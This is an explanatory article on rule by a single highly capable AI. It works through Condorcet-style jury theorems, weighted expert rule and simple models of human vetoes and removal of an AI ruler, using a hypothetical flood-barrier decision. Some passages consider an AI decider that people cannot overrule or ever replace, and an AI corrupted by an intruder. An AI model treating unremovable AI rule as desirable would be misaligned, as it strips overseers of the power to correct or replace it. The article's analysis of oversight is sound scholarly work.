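# Rule by a single highly capable AI: the argument from expert rule and the evidence for and against it

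## What it means to let one AI decide for everyone

Rule by a single highly capable AI means that one AI system makes the collective decisions that voters, legislatures and officials make today. The idea comes from the theory of collective decisions, where expert rule means that the most competent member of a group decides alone. If an AI were right more often than any person or electorate, expert rule would seem to imply that it should govern. No country has such a ruler, but according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), AI has gradually entered many parts of democratic government, largely without citizens' notice or consent.

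### One decision under four rules

A hypothetical city on a tidal river must decide whether to build a flood barrier. Its council has five members. One, a hydrologist, picks the better option on such questions 80 percent of the time, and the other four each do so 60 percent of the time. The city can also use an AI system that is right 95 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and we assume for now that the council members and the AI make mistakes independently of one another.

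Under simple majority rule, where every vote counts equally and the larger side wins, the council is right about 75 percent of the time. Under expert rule among the five people, the hydrologist decides alone and is right 80 percent of the time. Majority rule does worse because her colleagues can outvote her when she is right. If she has three votes and the others have one each, she prevails unless all four oppose her, and the council is right about 80.5 percent of the time, so the four weaker members add very little. If the AI alone decides, the city is right 95 percent of the time, and the council can't change the decision even if every member objects. The AI is then an AI decider, meaning that its output settles the matter.

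Competence, in these examples, is the probability that a decider picks the correct one of two options, averaged over many questions. That average can hide poor performance on some kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats a voter's general competence as the weighted average of her competence in each kind of case. Someone who is usually right may still be usually wrong about trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying, for example. An AI with 95 percent competence could be right 99 percent of the time on 95 percent of questions and only 19 percent of the time on the rest. If questions about unfamiliar kinds of storm are among the rest, the overall figure is of little use to the city. A single probability also gives both kinds of error the same weight, although building an unneeded barrier wastes money and failing to build a needed one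 may lead to deaths.

### Condorcet's theorem and its assumptions

The classic argument for letting many people decide is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose that a group chooses between two options, one of them correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that explains the gain. Adding two voters can change the outcome only if a single vote separated the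 two sides. The new voters correct a wrong majority if both are right and overturn a right one if both are wrong, and the correction is more likely whenever each voter's chance of being right exceeds one half.

On these assumptions, 101 mediocre judges would outperform the city's AI. But the assumptions are demanding, and independence is the hardest to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because many voters are exposed to the same causes of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even shared surroundings such as noise or heat. These causes produce correlated errors, meaning that when one voter errs, others are more likely to have been misled too.

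In the flood case, every resident may be relying on one survey of the river. Suppose the survey leads most of them to the wrong answer in one case out of ten and to the right answer in the other nine. A majority vote in a very large electorate will then be right about 90 percent of the time, and adding voters will not improve that. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved more generally in 2013 that, under weaker and more plausible assumptions than Condorcet's, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at a ceiling that depends on how often the shared evidence points towards the truth. An AI that works from the same survey could be misled by the same flaw. Its errors would then correlate with the residents' errors, which would make their votes a weaker check on it than if the errors were independent.

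Equal competence is no safer an assumption. Shteingart and colleagues show that majority rule is best when voters are independent and equally competent and neither option is more likely to be correct beforehand. When competence varies, the best rule gives each independent voter a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's competence. Adding weaker voters to an unweighted vote can then make the group worse, as it does on the hydrologist's council. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better, and adds that perhaps a few competent citizens would run a society more accurately than all its citizens together.

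### Whether there is a correct answer

All of these percentages rest on the assumption that the barrier question has a correct answer, and that the answer does not depend on how the city chooses. Some public questions do have such an answer, such as how high the river will rise next winter or whether a defendant committed the crime. But the right choice on health spending depends on what is worth having as well as on how hospitals work, and the barrier question is similar. Engineers can estimate the floods and the cost of construction, but the city must also judge how much it owes to the district that floods most often and how heavily to count residents who are not yet born.

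Some critics doubt that the evaluative part of such a decision has any correct answer. Schmidt and Sorota's *This Is No Way to Rule a Country* argues that algorithms can optimize efficiency but cannot decide between competing values. That first doubt has a partial reply. Jury theorems do not require moral facts that are independent of what anyone thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough, provided that it was in place before the decision. If the city has already resolved to build whatever prevents more damage than it costs, the decision about the barrier can be right or wrong by that standard.

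In practice, the more common difficulty may be that nobody has specified the question. Voters in a presidential election could be judging which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the answers can differ. An AI told to "do the right thing" about the barrier faces the same ambiguity. Somebody has to resolve it before anyone can measure the AI's competence, and whoever does so makes part of the decision.

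A question can also have a correct answer that people never learn. A question is scored if its correct answer becomes known, so that people can grade the deciders on it, and unscored if the answer never becomes known, arrives too late to use, or is disputed. How high the river will peak next winter is a scored question. The global temperature in 2100 is unscored because it will be known far too late to help anyone choose a forecaster now. A jury may never learn whether its verdict was true, since the evidence can be inconclusive however well the jurors read it. Whether the barrier was worth building will probably stay unscored too, because once it is built, nobody can observe the same city without it.

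A figure such as 95 percent can come only from scored questions. Anyone who applies it to the whole barrier decision assumes that a system that forecasts river levels well also weighs the interests of different districts and generations well. The forecasting record cannot confirm that assumption.

### Epistocracy, algocracy and AI epistocracy

Epistocracy is rule by those who are more likely to decide correctly. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), follows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in pointing out that they need not be a fixed class of superior people, since a group may have better access to the right answers on only a few decisions and for a limited time. A city that let hydrologists decide on flood defenses and nothing else would be epistocratic on that one subject.

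Algocracy is government in which algorithms make public decisions or tightly constrain them. Danaher takes the word from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who contrasted organizations in which algorithms structure what people do with markets, where prices do so, and bureaucracies, where rules do. An algocracy in this sense can keep human supervisors, and the term does not refer to computers seizing power.

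*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. This is narrower than algocracy, since a government may run on algorithms that are no better than the officials they replaced. The definition doesn't specify what the AI must be correct about. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* distinguishes a system that gathers data on citizens' preferences and acts on them from an "algocrat" that follows its own judgment about justice and the common good, and may set some preferences aside. The first system's decision on the barrier is correct if it matches what residents want, while the algocrat's is correct if it is just, which is far harder to check.

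### Four degrees of delegation

A city can give an AI more or less power over the barrier decision, and four degrees cover most of the range.

| Degree of delegation | In the flood case | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | The AI recommends a barrier and the council votes on it | The decision itself |
| The AI decides, subject to a human veto | The AI orders a barrier and the council may block the order | The power to block a single decision |
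| The AI decides, but people can remove it | The barrier goes ahead whatever the council thinks, and voters may later replace the AI | The power to change the decider |
| The AI decides for good | The barrier goes ahead and no vote can ever replace the AI | No formal power over the decision or the decider |

Part of this scale resembles terms that Danaher borrows from the debate about military drones. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can override it. In his example of tax enforcement, an algorithm might pick people to audit only when an official asks it to, or it might sort through the data constantly and issue recommendations and even court summonses, which officials then choose whether to carry out. In a fully automated system, officials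 would have no role.

The drone terms describe control over one decision at a time, so they don't cover removability, which is people's power to remove the AI from office and replace it. A city could have no say over the barrier and still be able to dismiss the AI that ordered it. Voters already have roughly this power over elected governments. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), an essay by a blogger who wants AIs to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, describes representative democracy as itself a form of handoff. The essay proposes a trial period first, in which people would make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. On a podcast by Forethought, the research organization that hosted the work, the blogger discussed whether the later handoff should be reversible. The alternative discussed was to "tie ourselves to the mast", which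 corresponds to letting the AI decide permanently.

People can have less control over an AI than their formal powers suggest. Officials who receive an algorithm's advice may become what Danaher calls "mere implementers" of its judgments, in which case the AI is effectively making the decisions. He adds that some systems rely on factors too complex for people to follow, so a person with the right to override a decision may struggle to use it well. There is also a case against letting even a very sophisticated AI move from advising to deciding. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defends voting partly on the ground that counting votes makes citizens' equality concrete and transparent, which AI-assisted methods cannot do. That is a reason to keep voting even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

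The flood example suggests why it is hard to settle whether they make decisions more accurate. If the five council members can overrule the AI only when all five disagree with it, and everyone's errors are independent, accuracy rises only from 95 percent to about 95.03 percent. If an intruder has corrupted the AI so that it always picks the wrong option, the unanimous council corrects it about one time in ten. A council that could overrule the AI by simple majority would correct it three times in four, but when the AI worked properly, that power would lower the city's accuracy to the council's own 75 percent.

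We therefore need evidence on two questions. When, and on what kinds of decision, would a single AI ruler decide better than people do? And do the votes people keep make the AI's decisions more accurate, or only protect against its failure?

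## Theorems on when one decider should outweigh all the others

The hydrologist's council did best when she had three votes and her colleagues had one each. The theorem behind this result gives the best weight for every voter, and we can derive from it exactly when a group should ignore everyone except its best member.

### Deriving the best weights

Suppose that before anyone votes, building the flood barrier and not building it are equally likely to be right. Each voter is right with some probability p, which may differ between voters but doesn't depend on which option is correct, and the voters err independently. Group F votes for the barrier, and the rest, group G, vote against it.

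If the barrier is the right choice, everyone in F is right and everyone in G is wrong. The probability of exactly these votes is then p multiplied across F, times (1 − p) multiplied across G. If the barrier is the wrong choice, the probability is (1 − p) across F times p across G. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds before the vote by the ratio of these two probabilities. The odds before the vote were even, so:

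odds that the barrier is right = (product of p/(1 − p) over F) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over G)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each voter gets a log-odds weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), and the barrier is more likely to be the right choice exactly when its supporters' weights add up to more than its opponents'. The weight is zero for a voter at 0.5, 0.405 at 0.6, 1.39 at 0.8 and 2.94 at 0.95.

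A voting rule assigns a decision to each possible pattern of votes. This one always picks the option that is more likely to be right given the pattern, so no other rule can be right more often. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in 1982. Shapley and Grofman reached it separately in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) and noted that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already had the same mathematics.

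In one of their examples, two members of a group are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either strong member alone. The best weights raise the figure to 92.7 percent. Under those weights, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the three weak members decides whenever they don't. Many sets of weights produce the same decisions, which is why giving the hydrologist three votes works as well as using her exact weight.

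A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, but their power over the outcome also depends on everyone else's weights. An AI has the same weight on a committee of three as in an electorate of a million, though it might decide every vote on the committee and have no effect in the electorate. If one option is more likely to be right from the start, the logarithm of its prior odds is added to the weight of the votes for it. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) also allows for the preferences and biases of whoever makes the final decision. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold for choosing an option shifts in a similar way.

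### The condition for expert rule

Expert rule is optimal exactly when the best member's weight is larger than all the other weights put together (assuming that nobody's competence is below 0.5). The strongest opposition she can face is everyone else voting the other way. If her weight exceeds the sum of theirs, she should prevail even then, and so always. If it doesn't, the group should overrule her on at least one pattern of votes.

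The hydrologist does not outweigh her four colleagues. Her weight is 1.39 and theirs add up to 1.62, so when all four oppose her she is right only 44 percent of the time. The city's AI, with a competence of 0.95, has a weight of 2.94, slightly less than the 3.01 of the whole council, including the hydrologist. A unanimous council should therefore overrule the AI, but because the difference is so small, the power to do so improves decisions very little. An AI with a competence above about 0.953 would outweigh all five members together, and no vote of the council could improve on its decisions.

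A small change in a weaker member's competence can decide whether expert rule is optimal. Shapley and Grofman consider three people with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best of them outweighs the other two and should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 0.65 while the best stays at 0.70, the other two together outweigh the best, and simple majority becomes the optimal rule.

An AI with a competence of 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, while a person with a competence of 0.6 has a weight of 0.405. Eleven such people together have less weight than the AI, so on a council with eleven or fewer of them, the AI should decide alone. In a larger group, votes for and against the AI's answer cancel one another, and the people can overrule the AI if its opponents outnumber its supporters by at least 12. If each person's competence is only 0.51, their weight falls to 0.04 and the margin has to be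 at least 115.

These leads are tiny in a city. If 1,000 independent residents, each with a 0.6 probability of being right, split 506 to 494 against the AI, the city should follow the 506 under the theorem. Such a close vote would be extremely unlikely, because these residents would normally split about 600 to 400 in favor of the right answer, a lead of 200.

### Why a weak crowd can beat a strong AI

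If independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, an equal vote among roughly 130 of them is right 99 percent of the time. If each is right 51 percent of the time, reaching that accuracy takes about 13,500 voters. Larger crowds are more accurate than the AI, and as they grow, the AI's vote soon hardly ever affects the result.

Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, proved how fast the error shrinks under the best weights. Let T be the sum, over all voters, of each voter's weight times the amount by which their competence exceeds one half. They proved that the group's chance of error is at most e^(−T/2) and can be small only if T is large. A voter at 0.51 adds 0.0004 to T, while the AI at 0.99 adds 2.25. But the contributions of independent voters add up without limit, and about 5,600 of these weak voters add as much as the AI does. The calculation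 assumes that every voter's competence is known, which is itself a problem.

So if human errors were independent and people were even slightly better than chance, AI rule over a large electorate would have no basis in accuracy. To deserve more weight than 100 independent people combined, each right with probability 0.6, an AI would need odds of being right of more than 1.5 to the power of 100, or fewer than one error in 400 million billion decisions. The case for AI rule over large populations must therefore rest on the claim that people tend to be wrong together or that they are worse than chance on the questions at issue.

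Condorcet's theorem reverses when voters do worse than chance. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports a general version that covers any spread of abilities: the majority of a large enough group is almost surely right if average competence is above 0.5, and almost surely wrong if it is below 0.5, even at 0.49. The log-odds formula gives worse-than-chance voters negative weights, so a city that knew about their bias could do well by choosing the opposite of what they voted for. No democracy is likely to adopt that rule, and a city that didn't know about the bias would do better with any AI above 0.5 than with a popular vote. But random ignorance leaves people near 0.5, so a large group falls below it only if something misleads many people in the same direction, which also causes correlated errors.

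### A shared cause that caps the crowd

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, the accuracy of its majority verdict approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading. The residents who relied on one river survey faced the same kind of limit.

To see how the cap arises, suppose that something misleads the city's residents in one case out of ten. Each resident is independently right 62.5 percent of the time in the other nine cases, but only 37.5 percent of the time in the misleading one. Overall, a resident is right in 0.9 × 62.5 + 0.1 × 37.5 = 60 percent of cases, the same as the voters in the calculation above. The table compares majority votes among these residents with those among people whose errors are fully independent.

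| Number of voters | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if a shared cause misleads voters in one case out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 89.6% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

The shared cause is barely noticeable with 11 voters but accounts for nearly every error with 1,001. The city cannot identify the misleading cases from the size of the majority, because the winning side gets about 62.5 percent of the vote whether it is right or wrong.

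Considering only cases of one kind can restore independence, but it can also undermine competence. In the example, the residents err independently within the ordinary cases and within the misleading ones, but within the misleading cases they are no longer better than chance. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* similarly treats votes as independent only after fixing all the causes that voters have in common. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two main premises, because whatever makes the voters' independence plausible tends to make their competence doubtful.

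Even weak influence from one opinion leader can remove the advantage of a large vote. Grofman and colleagues describe a group in which everyone, including the leader, is right 60 percent of the time when judging alone. Each of the other members copies the leader with probability 0.2. When the leader is right, each member is right 68 percent of the time, and the majority of a very large group is nearly always right. When the leader is wrong, each member is right only 48 percent of the time, and the majority is nearly always wrong. A very large group is therefore right only about 60 percent of the time, the same as its leader.

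Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, expresses this kind of influence as a correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated votes to 1 for identical ones. If leader and voters are equally competent, the correlation between two voters is the square of the probability of copying. For voters with a competence of 0.6, the guarantee of near-certain success in large groups holds only while the probability of copying stays below one sixth, or a correlation of about 0.028. A pollster could easily miss a correlation that small. For numerical estimates such as next winter's river level, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent judges would produce an average as accurate as that of a correlated group. At a correlation of 0.04, a thousand judges are equivalent to about 24 independent ones.

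### Two voters, then three

When errors are correlated within blocs of voters but not between them, Shapley and Grofman recommend finding the best rule inside each bloc, working out how often that rule is right, and then treating the bloc as a single voter. The city's million voters then count as one voter with a competence of 0.90 and a weight of 2.20, which is less than the AI's weight of 2.94 at a competence of 0.95.

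With only two voters, the better one should settle every disagreement. When the AI and the residents disagree, the AI is right 68 percent of the time, so letting the residents decide even some of the disagreements lowers accuracy. *Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, shows that if two voters toss a coin whenever they disagree, their accuracy is only the average of their competences, which here is 92.5 percent.

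This result doesn't require the AI's errors to be independent of the crowd's. Both accuracy figures include the cases in which both are right, so if the AI is more accurate overall, the cases in which only it is right must outnumber those in which only the crowd is. The result assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that nobody can tell in which disagreements the AI is less reliable. A city that could recognize the unfamiliar storms on which its AI is right just 19 percent of the time should let the crowd decide those.

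Under these conditions, the referendum doesn't make the decision more accurate, but it does provide information about how likely the AI is to be right. If errors are independent, the AI and the crowd agree in 86 percent of cases, and when they agree, they are right 99.4 percent of the time. When they disagree, the AI is much less reliable than usual, but the city still has to choose, and the AI is still more likely than the crowd to be right.

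A third source can change the decision itself. Suppose the city also has a panel of experts that is right 85 percent of the time, with a weight of 1.73, and that all three sources err independently. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan note that among three voters simple majority beats expert rule if any two weights together exceed the third. Here the two smallest weights, the crowd's and the panel's, add up to 3.93, more than the AI's 2.94. A majority of the three is right 97.4 percent of the time, against 95 percent for the AI alone, which cuts errors almost in half. The crowd and the panel both oppose the AI in about one case in twenty, and when they do, the AI is wrong 73 percent of the time.

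The panel and the crowd are each less competent than the AI, so neither could correct it alone. They can correct it together only because they fail for different reasons. If the AI's competence were above 51/52, or about 98.1 percent, it would outweigh the two combined, and expert rule would be optimal again.

### A test for overruling the AI

One test covers all these cases, whether or not the votes are independent. The pattern of human votes that the city observed has one probability if the AI is wrong and another if the AI is right. By Bayes' rule, people should overrule the AI only if the first probability divided by the second exceeds the AI's odds of being right. If the AI has a 0.95 probability of being right, its odds are 19 to 1, so the pattern must be more than 19 times as likely when the AI is wrong. At 0.99, it must be more than 99 times as likely.

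In the three-source example, the crowd and the panel both oppose the AI in 76.5 percent of the cases in which it is wrong and 1.5 percent of those in which it is right. The ratio is 51, well above 19, so the crowd and the panel should prevail. If the crowd objects but the panel sides with the AI, the ratio is about 1.6, and the AI should prevail.

The number of objectors doesn't settle the matter, because its significance depends on how people came to vote as they did. Shapley and Grofman show this with three voters, one of whom, nobody knows which, is always deceived by a malicious opponent. If the other two are each right 90 percent of the time, a randomly chosen voter is right 60 percent of the time, yet a majority of the three is right 81 percent of the time, against 64.8 percent for three independent voters at 0.6. A group does better than independent voters would when its errors fall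 on different people at different times. If all three agree, they must be wrong, since one of them always is. A group that knew this could raise its accuracy to 82 percent by rejecting whatever it unanimously supported.

Shared training data has the opposite effect. An AI that learned from the writings of a city's experts and residents may have absorbed their mistakes, and so may often be wrong on the same questions as they are. Suppose the crowd and the panel keep their overall accuracies of 90 and 85 percent, but each is right only 40 percent of the time when the AI is wrong. They must then be right about 92.6 and 87.4 percent of the time when the AI is right. If they are otherwise independent of each other, they jointly oppose a mistaken AI in 16 percent of cases and a correct AI in 0.93 percent. The ratio drops from 51 to 17, which is below 19, so people should no longer overrule the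 AI. A majority of the three would be right 94.9 percent of the time, marginally less than the AI alone.

In this example, the AI and the people are each as accurate as before. Correlation between their errors has alone made expert rule optimal, because the people are now worse at catching the AI's mistakes. For the same reason, a second AI system trained on much the same data would be a poor third source, even if its own record were excellent. The theorems don't show how strongly the errors of real systems overlap with one another and with human errors, so that has to be measured.

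People may also create the overlap themselves by asking the AI how to vote, which makes it their opinion leader. Suppose that each resident would be right 60 percent of the time alone and adopts the AI's answer with probability 0.2. When the AI is wrong, each resident is right only 48 percent of the time, so a referendum with a million voters will almost certainly endorse the AI's mistake. It will also almost certainly endorse the AI's answer when the AI is right. The winning share of the vote would still reflect the residents' own judgment, since it would be about 68 percent for a correct answer and 52 percent for a mistaken one, but that information is lost under a rule that counts only which side won.

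### How often expert rule is optimal by chance

Nitzan, Paroush and later authors also studied expert rule in groups that know how their members rank but not how competent each one is. They assumed that the competences are drawn at random from some distribution and asked how likely the best member is to outweigh everyone else combined.

If every competence between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, the probability that the most competent member should outweigh all the others combined is 67.5 percent for a group of three, 37.3 percent for four and 19.9 percent for five. These figures come from simulations by Nitzan and Paroush, reproduced in *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006). The same paper gives an upper bound of 0.4 percent for a group of ten. The probability declines similarly under other distributions, and *Optimality of the Expert Rule Under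 Partial Information* (Berend and Sapir, 2001) derives exact formulas for a wide family of distributions. For example, when log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, the probability for a group of n members is n × (1/2)^(n − 1), which is 75 percent for three members and about 2 percent for ten.

Simple majority rule is even less likely to be optimal, with a chance of 32.5 percent in a group of three and 2.2 percent in a group of five. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (Berend and Harmse, 1993) found that the gap in favor of expert rule widens as the group grows. In most groups of five, the best rule lies between the two and gives several members unequal weights.

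The 2 percent chance that expert rule is optimal is the chance that a group of ten should follow its best member even when all the others oppose her. She is still usually right, and the best member of a larger group is likely to be even better. Berend and Sapir (2001) call unanimous opposition to the best member the worst case, and consider the calculation useful for showing when a group should depart from a rule that otherwise serves it well.

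The declining figures describe a group whose best member comes from the same distribution as everyone else and leads by luck, so they don't carry over to an AI ruling a city of far more than ten residents. In such a group, the top weight grows slowly as members join, while every new member adds to the combined weight of the others. An AI isn't drawn from the human distribution, and developers can keep improving it while the residents' competences stay the same. Berend and Sapir (2006) also prove that the decline has exceptions. For some distributions, the chance that expert rule is optimal approaches certainty as the group grows, because the best member's log-odds nearly always exceed the sum of everyone else's.

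For a particular AI, then, the right method is to compare the weights directly, and the result depends heavily on what one assumes about people's competence. If people's competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, their average weight is 1.39, the same as the hydrologist's, and four people of average weight together outweigh an AI with a competence of 0.99. If everyone's competence is 0.6, it takes twelve people to outweigh the AI.

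When voters' errors are correlated, how competent an AI must be to outweigh them all depends on how many independent blocs they form. A city whose residents, experts and officials all rely on the same survey has a single bloc, and any AI more accurate than that bloc should decide alone. If there were two independent blocs, each right 90 percent of the time, the AI would have to be right 98.8 percent of the time. A third such bloc would raise that to 99.86 percent.

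## Models of what a human veto and the power of removal are worth

The theorems on weighted votes assume that each decider's competence stays the same. But an AI that is right 95 percent of the time in tests may become less accurate in untested conditions or after an intruder tampers with it, and its weight of 2.94 would then be too high. A city that can block the AI's orders or dismiss it has some protection against this, and simple models can estimate how much that protection is worth.

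### Accuracy and insurance

The votes that people keep may make decisions more accurate while the AI works as tested, and may protect against wrong decisions when it has failed. Suppose that the flood council and the AI err independently, and that a failed AI always picks the wrong option. The table shows how often the city is right, depending on how many of the five council members must object to overrule the AI.

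| Objections needed to overrule the AI | City's accuracy while the AI works | City's accuracy after the AI has failed |
|---|---|---|
| No number is enough | 95.0% | 0% |
| Five | 95.03% | 10.4% |
| Four | 91.7% | 40.6% |
| Three | 75.2% | 75.2% |

If q is the probability that the AI has failed, the city's expected accuracy is (1 − q) times the middle column plus q times the right-hand column, so accuracy and insurance both contribute to it. When q is 1 percent, letting a unanimous council overrule the AI raises expected accuracy from 94.05 to about 94.19 percent, and roughly three quarters of the gain is insurance.

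Requiring all five objections is best if q is below about 10 percent, requiring four is best if q is between 10 and 32 percent, and requiring three is best if q is higher. Two people who accept every number in the table could still disagree about which rule is best if one trusts the AI more.

They could also disagree about the stakes. If a wrong decision by a failed AI did a thousand times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the four-vote rule would be better than unanimity once q exceeded 1 in 9,000, and simple majority would be best once q reached about 1 in 2,100.

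Testing can't easily verify such low probabilities. To be 95 percent confident that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 5,000 decisions, the city would need about 15,000 independent trials without a failure. Even those trials would not detect failures that arise only after the AI takes office.

### When a veto is worth its cost

A model of the veto needs four more numbers besides q. People block a failed AI's decision with probability d and a sound one with probability f. A failed decision that nobody blocks costs L, and wrongly blocking a sound decision costs c. On average, the veto saves q·d·L and wastes (1 − q)·f·c, so it pays if

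q·d·L > (1 − q)·f·c

Suppose that people block half of the decisions that would fail and a tenth of the sound ones. Blocking a sound decision delays a useful project and does 1 unit of harm, while a failure that isn't blocked does 1,000 units. The veto then prevents more harm than it causes if the chance of failure is above about 1 in 5,000. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of failure above which the veto pays |
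|---|---|
| d = 0.5, f = 0.1, L = 1,000, c = 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| People catch only 5% of failed decisions | 1 in 500 |
| People block half of all sound decisions | 1 in 1,000 |
| People block only 1% of sound decisions | 1 in 50,000 |
| An unblocked failure costs only 10 | 1 in 50 |
| A wrongful block costs 100 | 1 in 50 |

A veto can be worth having even when reviewers are inattentive, provided that failures are catastrophic and delays do little harm. This changes when delay is also dangerous. If the river is already rising, blocking a sound order to close the floodgates could do as much harm as obeying a faulty one. When L and c are equal, and d and f are as in the first row, the veto is worth having only if the AI fails more than about one time in six.

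A veto can also be too weak. In the first row's case, people miss half of the failures. If q rises above about 1 in 560, the city therefore does better by blocking every order, which amounts to not using the AI. At q = 1 in 1,000, the expected loss per decision is 1.0 if the AI decides alone, 0.6 with the veto and 1.0 if the city blocks everything. At 1 in 100, the figures are 10, 5.1 and 0.99. A critic who believes the AI fails this often should oppose letting it decide at all, even with a veto.

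The veto is the best arrangement within this band only because people object more often to failed decisions (at rate d) than to sound ones (at rate f). If d and f are equal, objections carry no information, and the veto can never beat both alternatives. The result depends on the ratio of d to f, which can be measured only by observing real reviewers.

### Unequal stakes and second approvals

The same trade-off appears in the theory of voting. Nitzan and Paroush generalized the best voting rule by maximizing expected benefit instead of the chance of being right. Their rule adds two terms to the weighted votes, the prior log-odds and the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' net benefits. An option's net benefit is what the group gains by choosing it instead of the other option when it is correct. They illustrate unequal stakes with a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person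 might be considered worse than acquitting a guilty one.

Under this rule, the council should veto an order if the objectors' total weight exceeds the supporters' by more than ln((1 − q)/q) − ln(L/c). Suppose each member recognizes both sound and failed orders with the competence given earlier, 0.8 for the hydrologist and 0.6 for the others. With q at 1 in 10,000 and L a thousand times c, the required lead is 9.21 − 6.91 = 2.30. The members' weights total 3.01, so a unanimous council should block the order. If one of the hydrologist's colleagues sides with the AI, the lead falls to 2.20 and the order should stand.

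If the two errors are equally bad, the required lead is 9.21, which is more than any vote of this council could produce. Nitzan and Paroush prove that a decision-maker in this position should not consult the advisers. At q = 1 in 1,000 and the original stakes, the rarity of failure and its severity almost exactly cancel, and an ordinary weighted vote should decide. If q is above about 1 in 50, the city should block the order even if all five members approve of it.

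When everyone is equally competent, the rule becomes a qualified majority, meaning a fixed share of votes other than one half. Among 101 people with a competence of 0.6, 54 objections should be enough to block an order if q is 1 in 10,000 and a failure is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful block. If the two are equally bad, it should take 62. A companion paper, *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984), derives the best majority from the group's size, its members' ability and its prior bias toward the status quo.

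Nitzan and Paroush assume that advisers are equally likely to be right whichever option is correct. Reviewers who catch half of the failures and wrongly block a tenth of the sound decisions don't fit that assumption. An objection from one of them multiplies the odds of failure by five, while an approval divides those odds by only 1.8, so the city should give objections more weight than approvals.

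A qualified-majority rule also favors whichever option takes effect when neither side reaches the threshold. Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, note that requiring the same large majority for either option removes this bias but often produces no verdict. A city with a rising river can't always go without a verdict, so it has to choose whether the AI's order stands by default.

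Economists have studied a similar choice inside organizations. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) show that how an organization arranges its decision-makers affects which of these errors it makes. In their model, a project in a hierarchy goes ahead only if both units approve it, while in a polyarchy it needs approval from either one.

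Suppose that each of two units independently approves 90 percent of good projects and 50 percent of bad ones. A hierarchy of the two approves 81 percent of good projects and 25 percent of bad ones, while a polyarchy approves 99 and 75 percent. An AI whose orders need human consent is part of a hierarchy. Adding a second, independent reviewing body as good as the first would raise the share of failures that people catch from 50 to 75 percent and the share of sound orders that they block from 10 to 19 percent. With the original stakes, the second body would be worth adding if q were above about 1 in 2,800, and a third if q were above about 1 in 1,500.

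Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also account for the resources used to evaluate projects, including committees' time, and work out how large each kind of organization should be. Their comparison shows that the veto model is incomplete, because a veto can stop a harmful order but does nothing if the AI fails to order a barrier that the city needs. To correct that error, the council must be able to build the barrier without the AI's consent, just as a unit in a polyarchy can approve a project on its own.

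### Removing a ruler that has failed

A veto can block one decision at a time, while the power of removal limits how long a failure lasts. Suppose an AI ruler has a 1 percent chance of failing each year and, once it fails, governs badly until someone replaces it. If nobody can replace it, the chance that year t is bad is 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to an average of about 11 bad years over 50 years. The AI has a roughly 60 percent chance of never failing in that time, but if it does fail, the bad period averages about 28 of the 50 years.

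Suppose that people have a 50 percent chance each year of removing a failed ruler and installing a sound one. A failure then lasts two years on average, and the expected total falls from 11 bad years to about one. Even a 10 percent yearly chance of removal cuts the total to 3.8 years. An election every four years that always removed a failed ruler would cut it to about 1.2 years. Most of the benefit comes from having some workable way to remove the ruler, and much less comes from making removal fast.

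Voters may also dismiss a sound AI. If they do so in a fifth of all years, and each new system has a 5 percent chance of being faulty from the start, they install a faulty ruler about once a century. The original AI would fail by itself at the same rate, so mistaken dismissals roughly double the rate at which bad rulers arrive.

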